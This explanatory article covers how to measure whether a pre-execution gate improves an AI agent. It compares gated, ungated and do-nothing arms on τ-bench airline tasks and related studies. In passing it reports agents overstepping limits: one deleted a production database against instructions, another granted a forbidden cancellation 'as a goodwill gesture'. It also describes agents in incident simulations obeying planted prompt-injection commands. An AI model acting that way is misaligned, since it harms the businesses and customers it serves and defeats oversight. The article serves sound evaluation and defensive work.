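# Comparing a gated AI agent with the same agent ungated and with doing nothing

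## Agents, gates and the three arms

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools that let its output change things outside the conversation, such as by booking a flight, editing a file or issuing a refund. A gate is a check that can stop such an action before it takes effect. Developers add gates because agents sometimes do what their instructions forbid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Testing whether a gate helps requires a comparison with the same agent running without it, and testing whether the agent should have acted at all requires a comparison with doing nothing.

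### From proposal to execution

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a message or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A coding agent reads an issue, searches files and runs tests in this way, while a customer-service agent alternates between dialogue, policy lookup and calls to the company's systems, to take the two examples that Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) give in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*

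The model itself never touches the database. It produces text, and until the software acts on that text the tool call is only a proposed action. A gate is any check that sits between the proposed action and its execution, and it can allow the action, block it, rewrite it or escalate it to someone else. The check may be a few lines of code, a second model or a person. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use the plainest kind, a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database:

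g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

This function reads the database but never writes to it, and it calls no model, so the same proposal in the same state always gets the same answer. If the gate's own code crashes, the action goes ahead. (Engineers call this failing open. A gate that failed closed would block a legitimate action every time its code broke.)

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel an economy ticket that she bought three days ago. She has no insurance, her flight is running normally and she has changed her plans. The airline's rules don't allow cancellation in that case, but the agent agrees and proposes a call to the cancellation tool. Without a gate, the tool confirms that the reservation exists, marks it as cancelled and reports success without any error. With a gate, a few lines of code check the purchase date, the cabin, the insurance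 and whether she has already flown any leg, then block the call before it reaches the tool. A filter on the agent's final reply would act too late, because the reservation would already be cancelled.

### The airline tasks of τ-bench

The rules in that example come from a set of test tasks used in several studies of gates. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced the tasks in *τ-bench*. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) revised them in *τ²-Bench* and added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent may ask the customer to switch off airplane mode on her phone.

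In each task, the agent talks with a customer played by a second language model. That model follows a script covering who the customer is, what she wants, what she will settle for and what she does not know. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the tools read the database and six change it.

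The policy is several pages of ordinary prose. The agent may cancel a booking made in the last 24 hours, a flight that the airline has cancelled, a business-class ticket, or a trip whose insurance covers the customer's reason. It may not change the number of passengers. Before any change to a booking, it must list the details and get an explicit yes, and it must "deny user requests that are against this policy". The tools enforce little of this, and the policy includes a warning to the agent that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. Reddy and colleagues call such tools policy-permissive. The airline domain is useful for testing gates largely because its tools allow calls that break the policy. In the retail domain, many tools return an error when a call breaks the rules, so a gate there mostly repeats existing checks.

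The scoring program compares the database at the end of the run with the goal state that the benchmark's designers recorded for the task, and checks whether the agent told the customer what she needed to know. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run in the airline or retail domain passes only if the database matches and the agent gave the customer that information. There is no partial credit, so a run with three correct changes and one wrong one fails. The score does not depend on how pleasant or fluent the conversation was.

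In some tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. In task 48, for example, the customer gives a false timestamp to get a cancellation that the rules do not allow, and an agent that believes her fails. When refusing is all the agent should do, the goal state is the same as the initial database, so a policy of doing nothing can also pass.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, its contribution is

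C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and pass^k is the average over tasks. A task with three successes in five runs contributes 0.6 to pass^1, 0.3 to pass^2 and nothing to pass^5. Pass^1 is simply the average success rate.

The tasks have known faults. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, and the annotators counted 13 errors by the simulated customer that made it impossible for the agent to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. A score from one version is therefore a poor guide to a score from another, so a gated result should be compared with an ungated result from the same version. The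 models have also improved. According to Sierra, frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in these domains on the first try, which probably leaves a gate less to correct than when the tasks were new.

### What happens after a block

When a gate blocks an action, the rest of the run depends on how the developers built the gate, so two gates with identical checks can score quite differently.

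In the design that Reddy and colleagues tested, when the gate blocks a call, the agent receives a structured reason in place of the tool's result and may plan again. Ideally, it then explains the rule to the customer or offers something that the policy allows. On one airline task, however, the agent kept running into the rejection and never found a compliant plan. The reason can also give the agent a hint, such as that a ticket has no insurance, which the agent could have looked up but perhaps had not. Some of the improvement may come from that hint rather than from the block, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two.

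A gate can instead substitute a safe action. If the agent tries to add two free bags for a passenger whose fare includes one, the gate could rewrite the call to charge the standard 50 dollars for the second bag. The run can then continue, but the customer agreed to two free bags, so the airline policy would require a new confirmation for the charge. Substitution works best when nobody would object to the safe action, such as archiving a file that the agent proposed to delete.

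Ending the run is cruder. It prevents loops and repeated attempts to get around the check, but it can leave work half done. For example, a customer who wanted one flight cancelled and another booked may end up with only one of the two. The scoring is then based on the state of the database when the run stopped.

The gate can also escalate the case to a person. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have been able to spread widely despite their imperfect reliability because people approve their output before it takes effect. In an experiment, someone has to decide how to score escalated cases. If every escalation counts as a success, a gate that escalates everything gets a perfect score even though the agent has done nothing.

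### The arms and the two differences

An arm is one of the conditions in a comparison, run on the same tasks as the others. The gated arm is the agent with the gate switched on. The ungated arm is the same agent, configured the same way, with the gate switched off. The third arm is the null policy, which is to do nothing. The experimenter has to define it for each setting, because doing nothing can mean taking no action, refusing the request or leaving an existing process in place.

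Two subtractions follow:

gate effect = gated arm's result − ungated arm's result

net value = an arm's result − null policy's result

The result can be a success rate, a count of harmful actions or a sum of money, as long as both arms in a subtraction use the same measure. The gated and ungated arms each have a net value. For a measure where more is better, a positive gate effect means the agent did better with the gate than without it, and a positive net value means running the agent was better than doing nothing.

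Both subtractions have precedents. The ungated arm is an ablation of the gate. In an ablation, machine-learning researchers remove one component, run the system again and attribute the difference to that component. Barres and colleagues did this with the telecom tasks when they removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, to see how much of the difficulty came from guiding another party. The null policy is closer to the untreated group in a medical trial, which shows how many patients would have recovered anyway. Many trials instead use a placebo group, whose patients get a dummy pill and the same appointments and attention, so that only the active ingredient differs. The nearest equivalent for a gate is a random gate, which blocks as often as the real one but chooses the actions by chance.

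In all these designs, the gate effect depends on a result nobody can observe. If the gate blocks a cancellation in one run, measuring the effect of that block requires knowing how the same run, with exactly the same words from the customer, would have ended without the gate. That result is the counterfactual, the outcome under the condition that did not occur. A run is either gated or ungated, so one of the two results is always missing.

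Beyond the blocked action itself, the gated transcript is a poor guide to what would have happened without the block, because the block changed the rest of the conversation. The agent read a rejection, the customer reacted to what the agent said next, and every later step depended on that exchange.

Simulated tasks offer something better, since the experimenter can reset the database and start the task again with the gate off. Even then the new run is only comparable to the old one. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' temperature (the setting that controls deliberate randomness in the choice of words) at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied between runs, and the likely causes include rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changes in server load. The simulated customer is a language model as well, and adds variation of its own. Experimenters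 therefore estimate the missing results from averages, with several runs of each task in each arm. For T tasks,

estimated gate effect = (1/T) × Σ (mean gated result on task i − mean ungated result on task i),

where the sum runs over the tasks. The estimate deserves trust only so far as nothing but the gate differs between the arms, which is why Reddy and colleagues send both conditions through the same code. It is also an estimate of an average. What the gate did for one particular customer stays unknown.

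### What a lone figure leaves open

An invented report might read: "The gate blocked 130 actions and the agent succeeded 42% of the time." These numbers are close to what Reddy and colleagues found in one gated arm (132 rejections and a success rate of 42.0%), though they print the ungated rate next to the gated one. Both figures in the invented report come from the gated arm, so a reader cannot conclude any of the following.

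- That the gate raised the success rate. If the ungated agent scores 30%, the gate effect is +12 percentage points. If it scores 50%, the effect is −8.
- That the agent was worth running. If refusing every customer would score 48%, the gated agent's net value is −6 points.
- That the 130 blocks prevented harm. Some may be false blocks, which stopped actions that should have gone ahead, and in others the tool might have returned an error anyway.
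- That the gate mattered in many runs. An agent that keeps repeating a rejected call can collect twenty blocks in one conversation, so the 130 could come from 130 runs or from seven. The firing share, the fraction of runs in which the gate intervened at all, would settle this.
- That harmful actions no longer get through. The report has no count of misses, the harmful actions that the gate allowed.
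- That the failures were mild. A run that ends with the database untouched and a run that cancels the wrong family's holiday both count as failures.
- That the figure would hold up in a repeat. If it comes from one run of each of 50 tasks, it stands for 21 successes, with a standard error of about seven points.

Closer study of the gated arm could answer some of these questions. A reviewer could sort the 130 blocked calls into sound and false blocks, or search the transcripts for misses. But finding the ungated agent's score or the null policy's requires running those arms.

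## The same agent without the gate

Apart from the gate, the ungated arm has to match the gated one closely, because other small changes to the set-up can affect the success rate as much as a gate does.

### What must be the same in both arms

Both arms need the same model and settings, prompt (including the written policy), tools, tasks, step limit and simulated customer. The customer is easy to overlook because it is part of the test rather than the agent. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a study of a gate called JevAct, ungated GPT-4.1 passed 36% of the τ²-bench airline tasks on all three runs when GPT-4.1 also played the customer, and 26% when gpt-oss-120b played the customer. Some of that gap is probably chance, since a separate batch of ungated runs in the same study gave 42%.

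The software should be the same too, including the scoring. Reddy and colleagues use the same code for both arms, with two small patches that do nothing when no gates are attached. One patch passes each proposed call to the gates. The other deletes blocked calls from the record before scoring, because τ²-bench's scoring program replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the database that has no gates. Without this patch, a cancellation that the gate had blocked could go through in the replay, and the agent could fail the task for a cancellation that never happened in the original run.

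If a gate is added along with other changes, a comparison with the original agent can be misleading about the gate's effect. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares a plain agent with one that had to work through fixed phases, each with its own permitted actions. The phased agent passed 20.0% of tasks, against 46.2% for the plain agent, and its rate of unauthorised changes was no lower (4.4% against 4.3%). If the phases were mistaken for the gate, these results would suggest that gating lowers the pass rate without reducing unauthorised changes. The researchers then added a single rule to the plain agent, blocking any change to a record until a verification step had succeeded. None of this agent's 467 changes came before verification, and it passed 49.0% of tasks, too close to the plain agent's 46.2% to tell apart.

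An older published score can't meet these conditions. Reddy and colleagues' gpt-5.2 agent passed 71.6% of its airline runs with the gates on and 61.2% in the same set-up without them, a gain of 10.4 points. Comparing the gated score with Sierra's statement that frontier models now pass more than 80% of such tasks would instead make the gates appear harmful. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) warn in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that their airline scores are not comparable with published ones, because they used a different model to play the customer.

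A team should run the ungated arm alongside the gated one, because its own earlier ungated run can also be misleading. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 of 30 problems in its original baseline run and 27 of 30 in each of two reruns with the same limits. The reruns used a different computing cluster, which may have contributed to the difference. *TRACE* (2026), on agents that follow a moving target, reports nine evaluations of one ungated configuration on 1,380 episodes, with success rates from 42.5% to 45.3%. In side-by-side runs, one learned gate lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points. Comparing a gated run with the wrong ungated run could have shown anything from a loss of three points to a gain of nearly three.

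### Four gates on fifty airline tasks

When Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures they observed left a wrong database and no error message. They wrote four gates from the airline's policy:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation that the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown flights do not allow.
- The baggage gate blocks a change that misprices free bags or removes bags against the policy.
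- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-before-write gate blocks a change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

GPT-4.1 played the customer. The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times in each arm. For gpt-4o-mini, they then repeated the whole comparison with 15 new random seeds per task.

| Agent | Runs per arm | Ungated | Gated | Gate effect in points (95% interval) |
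|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | +10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication makes it unlikely that the gpt-4o-mini result came from lucky seeds. The replication had three times as many runs, but its interval is no narrower because both intervals come from resampling the same 50 tasks. More runs of those tasks can't show how the gates would perform on other tasks. The gpt-5.2 result has not been replicated and its interval almost reaches zero, so Reddy and colleagues call it only suggestive.

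The gates also made the agent more consistent. Gpt-4o-mini passed 8.0% of tasks on all five runs without the gates and 26.0% with them. On task 48, the one with the false timestamp, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate looks up the booking date instead of relying on the customer's claim.

### How much of the effect comes from runs where the gate fires

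A gate can't change a run in which it never fires. Up to the first block, the gated arm behaves like the ungated arm apart from chance. The overall effect is therefore a weighted average:

gate effect = p × (effect where the gate fires) + (1 − p) × (effect where it does not fire),

where p is the firing share. The last term should be close to zero, which leaves

gate effect ≈ p × (effect where the gate fires).

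In the gpt-4o-mini experiment, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, so p is 0.52. Success on those tasks rose from 18 to 43 of 130 runs, or 19.2 points. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 56 to 62 of 120 runs, which is 5.0 points with an interval from −5.0 to +14.2. The full formula gives

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points,

and the approximation gives 10.0. About four fifths of the gain, 25 of the 31 extra successes, came from tasks where a gate fired. For gpt-5.2, gates fired on 18 tasks, with a gain of 33.3 points there and a loss of 2.5 points elsewhere, and 0.36 × 33.3 − 0.64 × 2.5 again matches the overall 10.4.

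The remaining 2.4 points may well be chance, though some could come from how Reddy and colleagues sorted the tasks. They counted a task as firing if a gate fired in any of its gated runs. If the agent tries a forbidden call only occasionally, a task's five gated runs may contain no such call, so the task counts as non-firing, while one of its ungated runs does contain one and fails because of it. The non-firing tasks would then show a small gain for the gated agent even though no gate fired in them.

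How often the gates fired also depends on whether one counts tasks or runs. Gates fired in 83 of the 250 gated runs, or 33%. If the whole gain came from those runs, the gates raised their success rate by about 37 points. To check that figure, one would need to know which ungated runs the gates would have interrupted. Gates in the ungated arm could record each call they would have blocked while letting it through.

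Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent by replaying finished ungated transcripts through their own airline gate. With the model Qwen3-235B, the gate would have fired in 24 of 100 runs, all of which had failed. Rescuing all of them would have added 24 points, but switching the gate on added 15, from 39% to 54%. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the gate would have fired in only 7 of 200 runs, so it could hardly have added more than 3.5 points. The measured effect was +2.5, with an interval from −4.5 to +10.0. That agent's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed, and a gate that checks eligibility cannot catch those. For a third model, the researchers decided in advance to run the gated arm only if at least 15% of ungated runs contained a call the gate could catch. Only 3% did, so they did not run it.

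By the same arithmetic, a gate looks more effective on a hand-picked set of tasks. On eight airline tasks with many forbidden calls, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30.0 points. Gates should have no effect where they have nothing to do, and Reddy and colleagues ran two controls of this kind. On 200 function-calling tasks from the BFCL benchmark, the gate never fired, so the difference between the agent's scores, 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it, must be noise. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs when the gates were added. Reddy and colleagues trace most of that loss to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

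### Which gates did the work

To audit the gates, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counts as correct if the reference solution also avoids the call. They also removed the gates one at a time and measured the change in success. The audit covers five candidates, one of which, on basic-economy tickets, is not in the main suite.

| Gate | Firings | False blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed |
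|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation gate never blocked a call that the reference solution contained, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. Its precision and many firings support that, but the removal test is weak evidence, because removing the gate lost only 2 of the 12.4 points that the suite added. Running the cancellation gate alone would be a better test. With gpt-5.2, gates fired and success fell on three tasks, so a suite chosen on one model may hinder another.

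The researchers list several limitations. The gain comes from one domain. They looked for another and came closest with WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but only one rule ever fired when they tried five gates there. The gates work only for rules that a program can decide from the database and the proposed call, which excludes anything needing interpretation or human judgment. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to choose the suite, so a fairer trial would freeze the gates and use new tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no statistically significant gate effect on airline and retail tasks, so gates of this kind may not always help.

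### A gate that blocks giving up

All of these gates stop changes to a database, but a gate can also make an agent do more, as JevAct does on the telecom tasks. The agent's main failure there is giving up too early on the customer's phone problem.

JevAct has two checks for tasks with a written policy. Its write gate examines each proposed change. Program code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model called Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The hand-off check runs when the agent is about to transfer the customer to a person or tell her that nothing more can be done. If a required troubleshooting step is still open (for example, nobody has asked whether she is travelling), the check blocks the hand-off and gives the agent the missing steps. JevAct is more lenient than Reddy and colleagues' gates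 because it allows at most two revisions of a change and one of a hand-off, and then lets the next proposal through unchecked.

*Think Before You Act* compares each agent with and without JevAct, using the same model and three runs per task. On the 114 telecom tasks, all eight models improved with JevAct, and the share of tasks passed on all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. JevAct sent back far fewer proposals from the stronger model, 0.10 per run for Opus 5.5 compared with 0.61 for Opus 4.6.

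On the airline tasks, the researchers switched off the hand-off check because in offline tests it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in runs that the agent otherwise solved. With the write gate alone, the number of tasks passed in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. GPT-4.1 gained 10 points, while gpt-oss-20b lost 4 points, or two tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gate sent back only about one proposal in every 33 runs, so it could not have changed the results much. On BFCL, where JevAct uses two generic checks, all nine models passed more tasks in all three runs, with gains of 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the number of tasks solved at least once in three runs fell for five of them.

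The telecom gain may depend on the simulated customer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 in that role, success on all three runs changed by −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to +4.4. The checklist may also be partly tuned to the test, because the researchers used outcomes from 74 of the 114 tasks to decide which steps to drop and revised the checklist after reviewing results. The telecom comparison also switches the write gate and the hand-off check on together. The hand-off check probably accounts for much of the gain, given how these agents fail, but the experiment does not measure its share.

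### Separating the block, the message and the extra attempt

The gate effect combines the effects of the block, the message returned with it and the extra attempt that follows. *Think Before You Act* also returns a reason with each block, so its main comparison, like Reddy and colleagues', cannot separate these effects, though additional experimental arms can.

| Arm | Can a forbidden call still run? | What the agent learns | Extra attempt? |
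|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | Yes | Nothing new | No |
| Rules in the prompt | Yes | The rule, in advance | No |
| Extra attempt without a check | Yes, if the agent repeats it | Nothing about the call | Yes |
| Notice | Yes, if the agent repeats it | The rule and the reason | Yes |
| Uninformative rejection | No | Only that the call did not run | Yes |
| Full gate | No | The rule and the reason | Yes |

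Subtracting the result with the uninformative rejection from the result with the full gate gives the value of the message. Subtracting the result with the notice instead gives the value of refusing even when the agent insists.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the uninformative rejection on τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks with five Qwen models. Agents passed 72.7% of runs without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that reported only that the call had not run, and 70.9% with a gate that also gave the broken rule and a hint. With the fuller message, agents repeated blocked calls less often, and they more often met the missing requirement and then got the action through (9.1% of blocked actions, against 5.5%). But chance could explain the 2.0-point difference in success between the two gates. On the airline tasks alone, the uninformative rejection lowered success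 by 0.8 points and the fuller message raised it by 2.4, so there is no sign that blocking helped by itself. These agents seldom needed a block, since forbidden changes went through in only about 2% of ungated runs.

Sankar and colleagues ran each task only once per arm, and two conversations could diverge before any block. For the largest model, adding the message seemed to lower success from 75.9% to 71.2%. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with the bare rejection, the agent in the message arm never received a rejection, so the message can't have caused those failures.

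Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent information without firmly blocking its calls. In one arm, the software supplemented the results of the agent's lookups and changes with relevant facts, such as how old the booking was and which rules already forbade a change. In another, it rejected a forbidden call the first time and gave the reason, but ran the call if the agent repeated it. Every arm included the policy in the agent's prompt and consisted of 100 runs with Qwen3-235B.

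| Arm | Success | Difference from ungated in points (95% interval) | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 39% | – | 26 |
| Facts shown | 52% | +13 (1 to 25) | 4 |
| Notice | 49% | +10 (1 to 19) | 8 |
| Full gate | 54% | +15 (4 to 26) | 0 |

Information alone accounted for most of the gain in success, though the intervals overlap too much to rank the last three arms. Only the full gate stopped every forbidden change. In the notice arm, the agent sometimes went ahead with forbidden changes, typically under pressure from the customer. In one case, it announced a forbidden cancellation "as a goodwill gesture".

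The effects of the separate parts may not add up, either. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), a coding agent built on GPT-5 mini solved 281 of 500 tasks unaided. It solved 320 when the software only showed it the current state of its work, 321 when the software only intervened on redundant actions, and 321 with both. Each part alone produced nearly the whole gain, so adding their separate effects would give about twice the actual gain.

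The message probably matters more when the agent could not have worked out the repair alone. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested different wordings of tool errors. When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, every wording gave a recovery rate within four percentage points of the rate for a generic notice. When the agent lacked a permission, it recovered 53% of the time if the message named the login tool and 28% if the message vaguely asked it to re-authorise. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent that learned only whether a gate had accepted its work reached a mean output of 110.0, compared with 113.0 for one that also saw the measured numbers. With three runs and overlapping ranges, this difference is not evidence that the numbers helped.

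An extra attempt can help without any gate, because an agent that looks again sometimes corrects itself. *Think Before You Act* tests this on the airline tasks by sending back every proposed change once, right or wrong. GPT-4.1 barely gained from this, passing 28% of tasks on all three runs, compared with 26% without a gate and 40% with the full gate. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the figure rose from 32% to 42% whether changes were all sent back once, flagged at random at the gate's rate, or checked by the full gate. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the gate's judgments mattered for that agent.

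Two other designs give finer control over what a retry contains. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), on small coding models, includes blind retries, in which the model starts again with no record of the failure. It also uses a placebo message with as many bullet points as the real feedback but no facts about the failed test. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) changes the timing of a warning but not its wording, attaching it to the next sound tool result instead of the faulty one. The correctly timed warning did 0.9 points better (interval −4.4 to +6.1), so the timing made no detectable difference.

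The easiest alternative to a gate is to put the rules in the prompt. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before certain changes, on 115 tasks with no gate on the tools. GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its success rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%, and two other models showed the same pattern. An airline agent already has the policy in its prompt, so the comparable test would be to restate the gated rules more forcefully. Reddy and colleagues did not run that test. They argue that prompting could not help when a customer gives a false timestamp, because the agent knows the rule but has the facts wrong. That seems too strong, since the true booking date is in the database and a prompt could tell the agent to trust the record over the customer.

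## What counts as doing nothing, and what it scores

The third arm is the null policy, or "doing nothing", which can mean that the customer gets no reply, gets a refusal, or waits for a member of staff. These outcomes are not equally good for the customer, though the booking may look the same in the database an hour later.

### Four null policies

| Null policy | What the agent does | What happens to the case |
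|---|---|---|
| Empty run | Ends at once, with no message and no tool call | Nobody deals with it |
| Blanket refusal | Turns down every request | The customer hears no, rightly or wrongly |
| Hand-off | Passes every case to a person | A person deals with it, later and at a cost |
| Existing process | Never runs | Whatever handled such cases before carries on |

An experimenter can simulate the empty run and blanket refusal, because neither depends on anyone outside the benchmark. The result of a hand-off depends on how often staff get such cases right, how long they take and what they cost. The result of the existing process usually has to come from records. That process may be a call centre, a web form, a script that restarts a crashed server or the controller that keeps a distillation column steady in a chemical plant.

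The right baseline depends on the decision. A company considering an agent should compare it with the existing process, which the company will keep if it doesn't deploy the agent. A researcher interpreting a benchmark score should use the empty run, which shows how many points require no work.

A run in which the agent does nothing still needs a rule for when it ends. If the agent stays silent, the simulated customer may keep writing until the run hits its step limit, and a scoring program may fail every run that ends this way, regardless of the state of the database. An agent that closes the conversation immediately avoids this.

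### A refund, a falling share price and an outage

Suppose that 100 customers are each entitled to a refund, and an agent pays 95 of them correctly. An empty run and blanket refusal both pay none, so the agent's net value compared with either is 95 correct refunds. If staff would have paid 99, its net value compared with a hand-off is −4, although the agent may be faster and cheaper. A customer who gets no answer from an empty run will probably try again, but under blanket refusal she is told she has no right to a refund and may give up. A scoring program that checks only the database cannot detect this difference.

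The choice of null policy can determine whether a trading agent is scored as making a profit or a loss. Suppose the agent starts the day with $10,000 in shares, the price falls by 20%, and the agent sells some shares on the way down and ends with $9,000. That is $1,000 more than the $8,000 it would have if it had kept all the shares, but $1,000 less than if it had held $10,000 in cash. Holding cash is the natural null policy for an agent that starts with cash. An agent that starts with shares would have to sell them to hold cash, so for that agent doing nothing means keeping the shares. A gate that blocks a sale also leaves the agent holding the shares, so blocking can be riskier than allowing the sale.

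In an outage, the damage grows while nobody acts. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* tests gates on simulated incidents in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Without a gate, the agent often carried out the planted commands, and the blast radius (a measure of how far the damage spreads) was 0.736. The full gate reduced it to 0.145, but the agent needed 4.7 steps instead of 2.4 to contain the incident. Doing nothing would have avoided the planted commands but left the original fault in place. The value of the gated agent's slower repair therefore depends on how quickly that fault does damage.

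The value of a repair also depends on who else would have made it. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and would last four hours if nobody acted. The engineer on call would fix it in 30 minutes, while the agent fixes it in 10 but deletes data worth $50,000. Compared with an empty run, in which nobody acts, the agent saves 230 minutes and its net value is $180,000. Compared with the existing process, in which the engineer fixes the outage, it saves only 20 minutes and its net value is −$30,000, so a company that used the empty run as its null policy would deploy an agent that loses it money.

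### Baselines when the world changes by itself

Researchers who study the side effects of agents ran into the same problem several years earlier. They wanted to discourage an agent from making changes that its task did not call for, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each time t:

reward at t − β × d(actual state at t, baseline state at t),

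where d measures how much worse the actual state is than the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base d on lost options, meaning states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach as easily. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was before the agent began.
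- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is a change from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the person gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

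The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second environment, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to undo that departure, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there.

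Stepwise inaction has its own weakness, because taking no action can be disastrous. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering for a moment, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when the baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for this case, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. The null policy raises the same difficulty.

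Net value corresponds to the inaction baseline because it compares whole runs with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. A before-and-after comparison uses the starting state instead. In the outage example, an agent that cut a four-hour outage to ten minutes would still appear to have made things worse, because damage that was already under way would count against the agent. The two baselines are the same on the airline tasks of τ-bench, because the database changes only when the agent calls a tool. They may differ on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the customer might change a phone setting while the agent stays silent.

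The stepwise baseline is closer to what happens when a gate blocks a single action. Suppose an agent takes a server offline to repair it, and the gate then blocks the command that would bring it back online. The server stays down, which may be worse than if the agent had never started. Blocking every action from some point onwards doesn't turn the run into a null run, because the earlier actions have already taken effect.

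### What doing nothing scores on benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that ends every run immediately. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks.

It passes tasks in which the agent should only refuse, because nothing in the database has to change and often the task requires no information either. In one task, for example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and decline. An agent that never reads the message passes too. The null score is therefore

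(tasks whose goal state is the initial database and that require no information) / (all tasks).

For the airline domain, 38% of 50 tasks is 19 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the benchmark, arguing that only an agent with the ability under test should be able to pass a task. That seems right for a skills test, but as a measure of net value the 38% is partly deserved. In those 19 tasks, leaving the booking alone is the correct outcome for the airline, and an agent that cancels the ticket does more damage than one that stays silent. The 38% still overstates the null policy's value as customer service, since 19 customers never got an answer. Refusing every request or handing off immediately should also score 38%, because neither changes the database, although a customer would not consider silence, refusal and a hand-off equivalent.

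The retail score is much lower because few of the retail requests call for a refusal. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues later found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, while the earlier figure of 6.0% corresponds to about seven tasks. Corrections to the tasks between the two counts might explain the difference.

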